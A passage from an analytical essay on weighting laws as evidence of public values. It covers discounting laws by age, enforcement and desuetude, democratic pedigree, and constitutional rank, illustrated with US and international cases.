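
weight = 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

Suppose the half-life is 30 years, so a law loses about 2.3% of its remaining weight each year. In 2024, Arizona's fifteen-week law was two years old and would have had a weight of 0.95, while the 160-year-old ban would have had a weight of 0.025. If each law began with the likelihood ratio of 2.67 from the earlier worked example, the newer law would raise the probability of public support from 50% to about 72%, and the older one would raise it only to 50.6%.

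The 30-year half-life is invented, but it has a rough rationale. If adult life lasts about 60 years, half of today's adults were not yet adults 30 years ago. This turnover changes a population's values only if new adults disagree with their parents, which they do more on some subjects than others. American opinion on same-sex marriage reversed in about 20 years, while opinion on theft has hardly changed in centuries. A single half-life for a whole legal code will therefore be too long for some laws and too short for others.

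The choice of half-life makes a large difference. With a half-life of 120 years, the 1864 ban would have kept a weight of 0.40. An observer who could pick the half-life after seeing the laws could get almost any answer. It is therefore better to fix one for each subject in advance, preferably from data on how fast opinion on that subject has changed.

### When the clock should restart

A law's age should be counted from the last time legislators deliberately chose it, which may be long after it was first enacted. Congress could have let the expiring parts of the Voting Rights Act lapse in 2006 but renewed them, so their age should be counted from that year.

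In a routine recodification, by contrast, a legislature reorganises and renumbers its code and adopts the result in a single vote. The American Health Law Association's *Arizona Supreme Court Says 1864 Abortion Ban Is Enforceable* (2024) recounts that Arizona codified its abortion ban in 1901 and recodified it several more times. The ban got its modern section number in 1977, when legislators revised the criminal code. Counting the ban's age from 1977 would give it a weight of 0.34 in 2024, about fourteen times its weight if counted from 1864. But *Roe* had already made the ban unenforceable by 1977, and there is little reason to think that the renumbering reflected support for it.

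A useful test is whether legislators considered the particular rule and could have dropped it. In San Francisco's ordinance, for example, supervisors responded to objections by restoring a requirement that the police and the district attorney share data on domestic violence, along with reporting requirements on sexual harassment. Those duties are now better evidence of what the city's representatives value than they were before anyone tried to cut them. Passing the ordinance did not make the many provisions it left alone better evidence of those values.

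### Calabresi and Elhauge on outdated statutes

In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), Guido Calabresi argued that legislatures pass far more laws than they can keep up to date, and that some laws survive only because repeal is difficult. He proposed letting courts revise or abandon an outdated statute much as they revise their own precedents. A court would ask whether the statute still fitted the surrounding law and whether it was likely to have majority support today. If legislators disagreed with the court's decision, they could pass the statute again.

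Calabresi did not treat age alone as a defect. He objected to the alternative of giving every statute an expiry date because good laws would then lapse through inertia along with bad ones. A pure age discount has the same fault, and checking how well a law fits newer statutes can help correct it. But fit has the same weakness as Dworkin's method, because a decent law fits badly in an unjust code.

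Critics of Calabresi's proposal usually object that it would let unelected judges undo the work of elected legislators. The objection matters less when statutes are used only as evidence of values, because giving an old statute little weight doesn't take legal protection away from anyone.

In *Statutory Default Rules* (2008), Harvard professor Einer Elhauge made a narrower proposal that applies only where a statute's meaning remains unclear after ordinary interpretation. The court should then usually choose the reading that best matches current enactable preferences, meaning what today's legislature and executive would enact if they took up the question. The main evidence of those preferences is recent statutes on related subjects and the decisions of government agencies. Unlike Calabresi, Elhauge would have judges apply a clear statute however old it was.

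Elhauge's standard looks at current preferences, which suits an observer who wants to know what people value now, but it measures what can get through the political process, which may differ from what most people want. In the summer of 2024, the best estimate of enactable preferences in Arizona was probably the fifteen-week abortion limit, since legislators had passed it two years earlier and had just repealed the stricter ban. In November, voters chose Proposition 139 over that limit by a wide margin, so even a recent, valid and deliberate law was a poor guide to what most voters wanted.

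### Old laws that people support and new laws that they regret

Discounting by age gives little weight to very old laws that almost everyone still supports, such as those against murder. With a 30-year half-life, a murder statute from 1850 would now have a weight of about 0.02. This low weight means only that a vote in 1850 reveals little about people alive today, and newer laws provide plenty of evidence about their views on murder. Most US states rewrote their criminal codes, including their definitions of murder, after the American Law Institute published a model code in 1962.

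An observer can also give the survival of a murder law its own likelihood ratio. Suppose a legislature would keep its murder law for another decade with probability 0.99 if most people supported it and 0.01 if they did not, since everybody knows about the law and prosecutors use it. The ratio is 99. For Arizona's ban in the decade before *Dobbs*, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.95, a ratio of 1.04. The observer multiplies the age-discounted ratio from the original vote by the ratio from survival, so the murder law remains strong evidence and the ban does not. These figures are again invented, but the survival ratio depends on how many people notice the law, whether officials enforce it and whether anyone has tried to repeal it.

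The survival of an obscure law is poor evidence that anybody wants it. Defenders of tradition would give survival more weight, arguing that a law many legislatures have left alone has passed many tests. That is reasonable if the legislatures looked at the law, but often they did not. Christopher Leslie observes in *Creating Criminals* that calls to purge archaic laws from American codes rarely succeed. When Surani and colleagues examined one federal statute, it still required the Federal Reserve to report every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins, although the government had stopped making them for circulation by 2012. The Federal Reserve called the requirement pointless and had been asking Congress to end it ever since.

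New laws raise the opposite problem, because the formula gives a law its greatest weight on the day it passes, when legislators may be reacting to a panic. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with one senator voting against it. Such a law may reflect what most people wanted that month, but it is weaker evidence of their considered judgment or of what they would want a few years later.

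One remedy is to give a hurried law less than full weight until legislators have had a chance to reconsider it calmly. Congress had set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, which is better evidence of lasting support than the original vote. It renewed the other two temporarily and let them lapse in 2020.

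## Using enforcement and non-enforcement

Legislators may go fifty years without voting on a law, but police and prosecutors decide every year whether to enforce it. Enforcement uses up money and goodwill. A prosecutor who brings an adultery case has less time for burglaries, and a police chief whose officers fine people for swearing will soon hear from angry voters. Officials who enforce a law anyway probably believe that people they answer to want it enforced, which nobody could learn from the law's text.

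*Dealing with Dead Crimes* (Johnson, 2022) traces this argument to the legal scholar Alexander Bickel, who argued in 1961 that consistent enforcement depends on politics as much as enactment does. If a law's supporters can no longer get officials to enforce it, they may no longer be a majority.

Supporters of an unenforced law may still be able to block its repeal. Alabama's criminal code forbids adultery, although the official commentary on the provision acknowledges "strong sentiment" against punishing it. The drafters kept the crime because they doubted that a proposal to abolish it could pass. Legislators fear that a vote to repeal such a law will look like a vote for adultery. The legal scholar Thurman Arnold wrote in 1935 that people leave these laws unenforced so that they can carry on as before, and unrepealed "because we want to preserve our morals." Alabama's law may therefore be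 fair evidence that people think adultery is wrong but poor evidence that they want the state to punish it, so the two claims need separate weights.

### Measuring enforcement

Four measures are useful, and each needs different data.

| Measure | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions per estimated violation | Court records, and anonymous surveys asking people whether they broke the law | Estimates of violations are often rough |
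| Typical penalty | Sentencing records, including plea bargains | A mandatory minimum reflects the statute, not the judge's view |
| Share of the enforcement budget | Agency accounts or records of officers' time | Agencies rarely divide their spending by offence |
| Jury acquittals | Verdicts, and some estimate of how strong the evidence was | Few cases reach a jury |

Jury verdicts come closest to public opinion because jurors are ordinary citizens. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries that were willing to convict thieves but not to hang them often valued the goods at 39 shillings.

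Counts of arrests can mislead without an estimate of violations. In 2019, Johnson notes, American police made 500,395 arrests for possessing marijuana and 495,871 for all violent crimes. These similar counts don't show that Americans worried about the two equally, because marijuana use is so common. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Status of Marijuana and the Policy Gap with States* cites a survey estimate that 64.2 million people used marijuana in 2024. The years differ, but the figures suggest one arrest for every hundred or so users, and far fewer per violation, since many people use the drug every week.

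### Four reasons for a low rate

Suppose that prosecutors in one city bring ten cases a year under each of four laws. The figures are invented.

| Law against | Violations | Violations officials know of | Prosecutions | Prosecutions as share of all violations | Prosecutions as share of known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping | 12 | 11 | 10 | 83% | 91% |
| Bribing building inspectors | 5,000 | 14 | 10 | 0.2% | 71% |
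| Withholding migrants' wages | 5,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Sunday trading | 5,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Kidnapping cases are rare because few people kidnap. Bribery is common but secret, and prosecutors pursue most of the cases they discover. Few prosecutions are therefore no reason to discount either law.

The enforcement rates for unpaid wages and Sunday trading are identical, so the observer needs other facts to tell them apart. Migrants complain about unpaid wages, but officials ignore them because they cannot vote and many fear deportation. Nobody complains about shops opening on Sunday. The observer should discount only the Sunday trading law. Inaction on wages shows whom officials listen to, and most residents may well think employers should pay their workers.

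This mistake can be grave. For decades white mobs in the American South murdered Black people in public, and prosecutors rarely charged anyone. An observer who looked only at prosecution rates for these killings might have concluded that the law against murder was obsolete. Victims may also be too frightened to report a crime, and the crime will then look like the bribery example until somebody surveys them.

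### The desuetude test in West Virginia

Roman jurists accepted that a law could lapse through desuetude, meaning long and open disuse. They reasoned that people can declare their will by their conduct as well as by their votes. Johnson explains that the public had to disregard the law widely, in addition to it not being enforced, because a law might go unenforced simply because few people broke it. Nearly all American courts reject the doctrine because they hold that only legislatures may repeal statutes. West Virginia is the exception, and *Legal Ethics v. Printz* (Neely, 1992) sets out the test its courts use.

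In 1986 the owner of Kable Oil learned that his manager had embezzled from the company, and an audit put the loss at $395,515. The two men were close, and neither wanted a trial. The owner's son, a lawyer named Charles Printz Jr., negotiated repayment and eventually gave the manager a choice between strict terms and prosecution. The talks broke down, the owner went to the authorities, and the manager pleaded guilty. The state bar's ethics committee then asked the court to reprimand Printz, whose offer appeared to break a 1923 statute against taking money not to prosecute a crime.

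The test has three elements. First, the statute must forbid only acts that are *malum prohibitum* (wrong because the law forbids them), not *malum in se* (wrong in themselves). Neely wrote that even if nobody had been tried for an axe murder since Lizzie Borden's acquittal in 1893, the court would still allow a prosecution. But a parent might reasonably offer not to prosecute an embezzler who returned the children's education money. The court held that banning such offers "utterly defies both human nature and good sense."

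This element would have kept the law against murder from being discounted in the lynching example. An observer can't apply it directly, because deciding which acts are wrong in themselves requires a view about the values under investigation. The observer can instead ask whether people still condemn the act when they learn of it.

Second, there must have been "open, notorious and pervasive violation" for a long period. For evidence of this, the court relied on a legal ethics treatise, not a count of violations. The treatise described such negotiations as a normal part of handling embezzlement, which is reasonable evidence of what lawyers do but weak evidence of what the public thinks.

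Third, officials must have followed a conspicuous policy of non-enforcement. The last reported prosecution under the statute was in 1938, and the court found no reported case of a successful prosecution for this kind of offence in the United States in the previous 20 years. But published reports mostly cover appeals, so a search of them could miss people who pleaded guilty.

The court dismissed the complaint against Printz but voided only the part of the statute that stopped victims and their agents from seeking repayment instead of prosecution. A victim who demanded more than the thief had taken would still break the law. Observers should likewise discount only the unenforced part of a statute.

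In *State ex rel. Canterbury v. Blake* (2003), the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals reaffirmed the test in a case with better data. A 1981 statute required dealers in precious metals and gems to record their purchases, report them to the police within 24 hours and keep the items for ten days. Breaking it was a felony. When prosecutors in Fayette County charged a pawnbroker, the sheriff testified that he could find no record of its enforcement there. An investigator surveyed local businesses that bought or pawned such goods and found that none filed the reports. The prosecution argued that the statute was too young to have lapsed, but the court considered two decades long enough and held that the law had fallen into desuetude in Fayette County.

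The survey and the sheriff's search measured both violation and enforcement, as an observer needs, but they do not show that residents rejected the rule. Most had probably never heard of it, and might have supported it if they had, since it helps the police trace stolen jewellery. The court was deciding whether it was fair to punish one pawnbroker without warning, which doesn't depend on public opinion. The finding also covered only one county, so it would justify little discount when estimating the values of the whole state.

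### Johnson's test for dead crimes

Johnson defines dead crimes as those that people openly commit, that officials have long left unenforced and that no longer reflect majority views. Johnson proposes a test in which a defendant must first show that, for some material period, officials did not meaningfully enforce the law although people openly disregarded it. Arrests that merely give the police an excuse for a search do not count as meaningful enforcement, nor do charges that prosecutors add as a backup to more serious ones. The state must then prove that it has a substantial interest in preventing the conduct and that the law directly advances that interest.

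A law against sex outside marriage would probably fail, because a state might cite its interest in reducing sexually transmitted disease but would struggle to prove that the ban helps. Other laws survive because of the second step. In 1953 the US Supreme Court upheld the prosecution of a Washington restaurant for refusing to serve Black customers, under two statutes that officials had not enforced for more than 75 years. Johnson agrees with the result because the government had a substantial interest in reducing racial discrimination.

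The second step requires judging whether a law serves a good enough purpose, so it helps an observer no more than the idea of acts wrong in themselves. The observer can reach the same result in the restaurant case by asking who was harmed. Black Washingtonians had little power to make officials act, so the long failure to enforce these laws is more like the case of unpaid wages than that of Sunday trading.

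Johnson also gives evidence that dead crimes still do harm. In the 1990s an Idaho prosecutor charged eight pregnant schoolgirls and their boyfriends with fornication. Most of the girls had applied for public assistance, and the prosecutor complained about the cost to taxpayers. Martin Luther King Jr. was the first person charged under Alabama's law against perjury on tax returns. Neither case is good evidence that the public cared about the offence charged.

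Civil courts also rely on criminal laws that are no longer enforced. In *Jarrett v. Jarrett* (1979), the Illinois Supreme Court approved taking custody of children from a divorced mother who lived with her boyfriend, and treated the state's fornication law as a statement of its moral standards. The last recorded successful prosecution under that law was in 1916. The court inferred values from the statute without discounting it for disuse.

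### Selective enforcement

A law can go unenforced against most people and still be enforced against a minority. New Jersey has a law, older than the car, that requires bells on bicycles. In 2018 an officer used it to stop a Black cyclist who seemed to be acting "suspiciously". An Illinois officer arrested a woman for riding without a bell and admitted that the real reason was suspicion of prostitution.

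In a hypothetical city, 90,000 cyclists lack a legally required bell, and 9,000 of them live in one poor district. Police stop 200 of the 90,000 in a year, 180 of them in that district. The overall rate is about 0.2%, but the district's rate is 2%, 80 times the 0.025% rate elsewhere. From these stops, an observer can learn something about how the police see the district, but almost nothing about attitudes to bells. The observer should calculate rates separately for different groups. If officials ignore a violation by people who could get them fired by complaining, the low rate for those people is usually the better guide to what the majority thinks of the conduct. Unequal rates can have other causes, such as more complaints from one area, so the observer should check for these first.

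Selective enforcement can increase as a law loses support. New York State decriminalised possession of small amounts of marijuana in the late 1970s, yet arrests for possession in New York City rose more than tenfold after the mid-1990s. Johnson points out that when more people break a law, the police have more opportunities to use the law as a pretext.

### A checklist for discounting

With these changes, the court's three elements and Johnson's first step become a list of questions about any law that officials seldom enforce:

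1. Do many people break the law? If hardly anyone does, a lack of prosecutions is no reason to discount it.
2. Do officials know about the violations and have the means to act? If not, keep the weight as it is.
3. Are there victims who want officials to act but lack the power to make them? If so, don't discount the law for non-enforcement.
4. How many prosecutions remain after removing pretexts and backup charges, and whom do they target?
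5. Has non-enforcement lasted for years and continued under different governments? A short lapse justifies only a small discount.
6. Do people still condemn the conduct? If they do, discount the law as evidence that they want punishment, but not as evidence that they think the conduct wrong.
7. Which provisions, and which places, does the evidence cover? Limit the discount to those.

An observer might give the invented Sunday trading law a weight of 0.1. A likelihood ratio of 2.67 would then shrink to 1.10, and the law would raise the probability that most people want shops closed from 50% to only 52%.

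When people openly disregard a law and officials let them, this may also be positive evidence that people reject the law. A discount weight cannot express that, so the observer would need a separate likelihood ratio, as with a law's survival. The observer should not count the same non-enforcement in both the weight and the ratio.

### Federal cannabis law

Governments sometimes leave a law unenforced as a deliberate policy. The US Congress placed marijuana in Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, in 1970. By March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, 40 states had comprehensive laws allowing medical use and 24 allowed recreational use. Since the 2015 fiscal year, Congress has funded the Justice Department on the condition that it not spend money preventing states from implementing their medical marijuana laws.

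The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that courts read the rider as barring federal prosecution of medical activities that state law permits. The rider does not make those activities legal under federal law. It also does not protect recreational users, although recent administrations have not prioritized prosecuting people who follow their state's recreational laws.

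For medical use, the checklist supports a large discount on the 1970 ban. Patients and dispensaries have acted openly, and federal restraint has lasted for more than a decade under presidents of both parties. Congress has also chosen this policy repeatedly, which is better evidence than neglect. But each renewal is weaker evidence than a separate vote would be, because the rider is a small part of a large spending bill. Marijuana Moment, a news site, reported that in 2026 a House committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill that would renew the rider and also block a wider relaxation of federal marijuana controls. A member who voted for the bill may have cared about either provision or neither.

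The evidence on recreational use is less clear. Federal prosecutors may hold back because they lack staff, because they think states should decide, or because the president wants to avoid a fight. Presidents can also neglect laws that most people support, perhaps to please an industry. Restraint is a better sign of public indifference when it continues after the other party takes office, as federal restraint on cannabis has. But state and local police make nearly all marijuana arrests, so an observer who studied only federal prosecutors would think Americans had stopped punishing users long before they did.

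Federal law has since moved partway towards practice. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved marijuana covered by state medical licences to the less restrictive Schedule III, citing the states' long record of regulating it. The department also opened a hearing on moving the rest. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that the parties had filed their final briefs by early November. Even if all marijuana moves to Schedule III, recreational use will remain a federal crime.

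### Enforcement by an unaccountable state

Enforcement is evidence of public values only if officials suffer for enforcing laws that the public dislikes. Without free elections, they suffer much less. East German courts convicted tens of thousands of people for trying to leave the country without permission, and the government spent heavily on guarding its border, but voters could not remove the officials responsible or refuse to pay for the guards.

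Suppose the probability of such heavy enforcement was 0.9 if most East Germans supported the ban and 0.95 if most opposed it, since opponents would try to leave more often. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.95, so the convictions are not evidence of support and should not raise the law's weight. The same applies in a democracy when officials enforce a law mainly against people who cannot vote.

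When an unaccountable state stops enforcing a law, the change can be evidence of what its people value. After the 2022 protests, many Iranian women stopped covering their hair in public, and police often left them alone although the law still required head coverings. Enforcement has varied since then, but a government that can arrest people with little political risk usually backs down only when opposition is broad or intense. The periods of restraint are therefore better evidence of what Iranians think about the headscarf law than the earlier years of arrests.

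## Weighting by democratic pedigree and constitutional rank

East German officials could enforce a law that most people hated because voters could not remove them. Legislators are in the same position towards anyone they govern who has no vote. A law's democratic pedigree is how far the people it governs took part in making it, directly or through representatives. An observer can score it with five questions:

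1. Who could vote for the people who made the law?
2. How fairly did the electoral system share out seats?
3. Did legislators debate the law, or did someone bury it in a larger bill?
4. Did the people it burdens have effective representatives?
5. Did a referendum or a later election confirm it?

Arithmetic partly answers the first question. If a share *s* of adults can vote and a share *v* of those voters support a law, then support among all adults lies between *s* × *v* and *s* × *v* + (1 − *s*), depending on the views of the adults who can't vote. If only men can vote and 60% of voters support a law, support among all adults could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. White people made up about a fifth of South Africa's population in 1950, so if 60% of them supported a law, support among all South Africans could have been anywhere from about 12% to 92%.

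For the second question, a common measure is the smallest share of the population that could elect a majority of a chamber. In the early 1960s this was about 25% for Alabama's senate, because legislators had not redrawn the districts for six decades. Dividing that share by 50%, the figure for perfectly equal districts, gives a score of 0.5. The US Senate would score below 0.4 today, because the 26 least populous states contain under a fifth of Americans.

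### V-Dem's country scores

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes yearly scores for almost every country that measure some of what this weighting requires. More than 3,500 country experts rate institutions, typically on five-point scales, and a statistical model combines their answers (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023, *The comparative constitutional compliance database*).

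V-Dem's electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and has five components: suffrage, clean elections, elected officials, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of the components and the other half is their product. Because of the product, a country that scores close to 0 on one component cannot fully make up for it with the others.

The index is an imperfect measure of pedigree. Its suffrage component counts everyone with the legal right to vote, including Black Southerners whom officials kept off the electoral rolls in 1950, so that exclusion can only show up in other components. The index also scores a whole country for a given year, so a budget that legislators debated for months gets the same score as a rider they passed without reading in the same year.

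Gutmann and colleagues found that V-Dem's broadest questions can produce strange results. Experts' answers on how far each country's executive respected the constitution placed present-day China above the United States, and some countries received ratings for years before they were independent or had a constitution. Gutmann and colleagues still rely on V-Dem's narrower questions, such as whether the authorities allow peaceful assemblies. An observer should also rely on the narrower questions, and should put less trust in scores for years before 1900, for which V-Dem has fewer experts per country.

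### Scoring the Comstock Act

In March 1873 the US Congress passed the Comstock Act, which made it a crime to mail obscene material, contraceptives or anything intended to cause an abortion. The Act is named after Anthony Comstock, who campaigned for it. The target population here is American adults in 1873. The facts in the table are real, but the scores are invented.

| Question | Evidence | Score |
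|---|---|---|
| Who could vote? | Most men, but no women in any state | 0.5 |
| How fairly were seats shared? | House seats roughly followed population, but every state had two senators | 0.7 |
| Did legislators debate it? | For less than an hour, in the last days of a session | 0.1 |
| Did those it burdened have representatives? | Women seeking contraception had no vote, though doctors and publishers did | 0.2 |
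| Did a later vote confirm it? | Voters never decided on it directly, but Congress kept the ban on contraceptives until 1971 | 0.5 |

The average of the five scores is 0.40 and their product is 0.0035. Averaging these two figures, much as V-Dem does, gives a discount weight of about 0.20. This weight would shrink a likelihood ratio of 2.67 to 1.22, so the act would raise the probability that most adults supported it from 50% to 55%. Using the average alone would raise it to 60%, and using the product alone would hardly change it, so an observer needs to choose the rule for combining scores before scoring any laws.

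The first and fourth scores are both low because women could not vote, so the total partly counts one fact twice. Dropping the fourth question raises the weight only to 0.23. Changing the target population has a larger effect. If the observer wanted to know what American men valued, the first score might rise to 1 and the fourth to 0.8, which would give a weight of 0.32, still low because of the lack of debate.

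### Ely and footnote four

An observer also needs to know what the people without a vote would have wanted. In Mississippi in 1964, only about 7% of eligible Black residents were registered to vote. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act that year, although many of the people most likely to support it could not vote. Excluding a law's supporters makes it harder to pass, so their exclusion is no reason to discount the act. It would be a reason to discount a law that burdened the people who were excluded.

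American constitutional law has a well-known version of this idea. In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld the Filled Milk Act and held that judges should normally presume economic laws constitutional. In the fourth footnote, Justice Harlan Stone suggested that some laws might deserve closer scrutiny, including those that restrict the political process and those aimed at racial, religious or national minorities. Stone wrote that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might stop ordinary politics from protecting them.

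The legal scholar John Hart Ely built a theory on the footnote in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). Ely thought that judges should not impose their own values on legislatures but should step in when representation fails. It fails when those in power keep voters from removing them, or when representatives of a majority disadvantage a minority out of hostility or prejudice. Ely was most suspicious of legislators who burden people unlike themselves, and much less suspicious of a white majority that disadvantages white people.

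Ely's argument about laws that discriminate against women shows how a law's age can affect its democratic pedigree. Women are a majority and can vote, so he did not think they needed special protection from new laws. But many laws that treated women differently dated from before women could vote, and he argued that courts could strike those down and let legislators reconsider. If a legislature passed such a law again, it would count as new.

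Applied as a discount, the theory gives less weight to a law that burdens a group without effective representation and spares the lawmakers' own voters. How large the discount should be depends on what the observer is estimating. If a tenth of adults cannot vote and 60% of the rest support a law, support among all adults is between 54% and 64%, a majority whatever the excluded group thinks. Excluding a small minority, however unjust, therefore justifies little discount to the law as evidence of majority preference. But the law deserves almost no weight as evidence of what the excluded minority values. It is also poor evidence of considered judgment, because legislators never had to hear the objections of the people it burdens.

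Laurence Tribe, another constitutional scholar, objected in 1980 that nobody can identify a failure of representation without making moral judgments. Every burglary law disadvantages burglars, and no legislator takes their side, but few people regard them as victims of prejudice. An observer estimating majority preference can mostly avoid this problem, because there are too few burglars to change the estimate. But an observer estimating what people would think after a fair hearing can't avoid it, because someone must decide who deserves to be heard.

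Bruce Ackerman argued in 1985 that the footnote picks out the wrong groups. A discrete and insular minority can organise relatively easily, because its members know one another and can agree on what they want. Large, scattered groups, such as milk drinkers, find this harder. The footnote would not have protected milk drinkers even in the case in which it appeared, so detecting lobbying requires a separate test.

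### Linde's "due process of lawmaking"

American courts often ask whether a law is a rational way of achieving a legitimate purpose. In the 1976 article "Due Process of Lawmaking", Hans Linde, who soon afterwards joined the Oregon Supreme Court, argued that this question misunderstands legislation. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and many bills are compromises with no single purpose. Linde thought courts should instead ask whether legislators followed the rules for making law.

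Linde's point about purpose also gives observers reason for caution, because a majority can vote for a text without sharing a value. Some members of Congress may have voted for the Endangered Species Act because they cared about wild animals, and others because they hoped to protect hunting or to please a chairman.

His emphasis on procedure suggests how to assess the third question. We can check whether the bill had a hearing, whether members had time to read it, and whether there was a recorded vote on this provision or only on the whole bill. Most US state constitutions limit each bill to one subject, which makes a vote on a state law easier to interpret than a vote on a federal spending bill. Federal courts rarely examine such matters, because since 1892 they have accepted the presiding officers' signatures as proof that Congress passed a bill, but observers can read the official record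 themselves.

Legislators sometimes prolong a debate to block a bill. The Senate spent about 60 working days on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 largely because Southern senators were filibustering it. Still, voters had months to hear the arguments and write to their senators before 71 senators voted to end the debate. That November, Lyndon Johnson, who had signed the act, won 61% of the vote against Barry Goldwater, who had voted against it. The result is only moderate evidence that voters endorsed the act, because they had other reasons to reject Goldwater, including fear of nuclear war.

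### Radbruch's formula and Hart's reply

None of these tests assesses whether a law is good. Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher who had been justice minister in the 1920s and lost his university post under the Nazis, thought lawyers must consider this in extreme cases. In 1946 he proposed what became known as Radbruch's formula, under which judges should normally apply an unjust statute because legal certainty has value, but should refuse if its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. Under the formula, a statute is not law at all if its makers did not aim at justice and deliberately betrayed equality.

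In 1968 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used the formula to hold that a 1941 decree stripping Jewish emigrants of their citizenship had been void from the start. German courts relied on it again in the 1990s when they convicted East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Radbruch in a 1958 article. He discussed a woman who got rid of her husband in 1944 by reporting his remarks about Hitler. A court sentenced the husband to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. After the war, a court convicted the woman. Hart believed that the judges had declared the Nazi statute invalid, although later research showed that they had reasoned differently. He thought it more honest to say that the statute had been law but was too evil to obey. He argued that anyone who wanted to punish her should admit they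 were applying a new law to past conduct, and defend that as the lesser evil.

Hart's separation of what the law is from what it ought to be suits an observer, who must also separate both from what the law shows about people's values. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 deserve very little weight as evidence of what Germans valued, and the tests of pedigree alone are enough to show this. An all-Nazi Reichstag passed the laws unanimously after the government had banned every other party.

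Radbruch's formula would make a difference if a fair referendum approved an equally vicious law. The formula would give that law a weight of 0, even though the law would be accurate evidence of vicious values. It is therefore better suited to deciding what to do with an estimate of values than to making one. The same is true of international human rights law, which Kolt and colleagues mention as a possible standard for AI systems where domestic law is unjust.

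### The case for constitutional rank

Constitutional rank is a law's place in the hierarchy of constitution, statute and regulation. Many theorists expect higher-ranking law to express deeper values. Versteeg's *Unpopular Constitutionalism* explains that these theorists see constitutions as the product of rare moments when people rise above short-term interests, and ordinary statutes as the product of everyday bargaining. More than 40% of constitutions also require approval by referendum, which gives the public a reason to pay attention.

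Supermajority requirements make a law's passage stronger evidence that most people support it. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Suppose an amendment would have a 10% chance of succeeding if most people supported it and a 0.5% chance if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 20, so success would raise the probability of majority support from 50% to about 95%.

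Failure would lower it only to about 47%, because most amendments fail even if the public likes them. In 1972 Congress approved an amendment guaranteeing equal rights regardless of sex. Too few states ratified it by the 1982 deadline, although polls found that most Americans were in favour. So if a constitution omits something, that is very weak evidence that people reject it.

Endurance is harder to interpret, because the rules that make an amendment hard to pass also make it hard to repeal, so a provision can outlast its support by generations. Thirteen states can block any amendment, and the thirteen least populous contain under 5% of Americans. Suppose an entrenched clause has a 0.999 probability of surviving another decade if most people support it and a 0.98 probability if they do not. Its survival then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02 in favor of majority support. A constitutional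 clause can therefore be strong evidence of the values of those who adopted it but almost no evidence of the values of people living under it now.

### Constitutions and public opinion

Versteeg tested whether constitutions reflect popular values by comparing 12 provisions with nearly half a million survey responses collected in 90 countries between 1981 and 2010. The link between what people valued and what their constitution contained was generally weak or absent. When South Africa adopted its 1996 constitution, which bans discrimination by sexual orientation, 88% of South Africans considered homosexuality morally unacceptable. In the Netherlands only 22% opposed it, but the constitution did not mention it.

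Some of the comparisons are loose. Versteeg matched the right to strike with a question about whether people had gone on strike or might, and someone who would never strike can still want others to have the right. A country may also protect by statute what its constitution leaves out, as the Netherlands did for gay people. But Versteeg reports that changing the questions and the grouping of answers did not alter the results.

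She attributes this to drafters borrowing from international human rights norms and ready-made models. A borrowed clause is weaker evidence of a population's values, because a country may adopt it whatever its people think. According to Good Authority's *The failure of constitutional torture prohibitions*, about 84% of constitutions ban torture. Suppose half of all populations care strongly about the issue. Even if all their constitutions banned torture, 68% of the others would have to ban it too, so the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1.47. Rare clauses can in principle be more revealing, but they aren't always. For example, South Africa's constitution was among the 4% that protected people from discrimination by sexual orientation in 2010.

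### Law and Versteeg's "sham constitutions"

Governments can also write rights into a constitution without intending to respect them. In "Sham Constitutions" (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg measured how often this happens. They analysed 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010, and recorded which of 15 rights each contained, including rights to a fair trial, to vote and to education. They gave each country up to one point per right for protecting it in practice, using human rights data that mostly began in 1981. A country's score is its points for the rights in its constitution divided by the number of those rights, so a country that promises ten rights and earns four points on them scores 0.4.

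*Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (Law, I-CONnect, 2012) reports that Sudan scored worst on keeping its constitutional promises, closely followed by Zimbabwe. A Ugandan law lecturer had just called Uganda's constitution a farce, but Uganda was not among the worst 25. Because the score doesn't measure freedom, a repressive government that promises little can do fairly well.

Gutmann and colleagues point out that Law and Versteeg had to combine five sources on practice and use crude substitutes for some rights, such as life expectancy for the right to health. They built their own database, which covers 14 constitutional rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020 and takes all its information on practice from V-Dem. When they scored countries by Law and Versteeg's method, the two sets of scores for 2010 had a correlation of 0.77. Compliance correlated much more strongly with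 democracy (0.72) than with income per person (0.26). An observer therefore has more reason to doubt a dictatorship's bill of rights than a poor democracy's.

Law and Versteeg found in *Constitutional Variation Among Strains of Authoritarianism* that civilian dictatorships are less candid in their constitutions than monarchies or military regimes, probably because they depend more on approval at home and abroad. A clause that openly restricts rights is therefore better evidence of a dictatorship's intentions than one that guarantees them.

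A longer list of rights does not mean that a government protects them better. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) followed 96 new constitutions. Countries whose constitutions were in the top quarter for number of rights later scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on a human rights index than the rest. Chilton and Versteeg suggest that when a constitution contains many rights, governments can use one as an excuse to violate another, but they could not rule out other causes. Gutmann and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of promises and the share that governments kept. In *Rights without Resources*, Chilton and Versteeg (2017) found that constitutional rights to education and healthcare led to no meaningful increase in spending on them.

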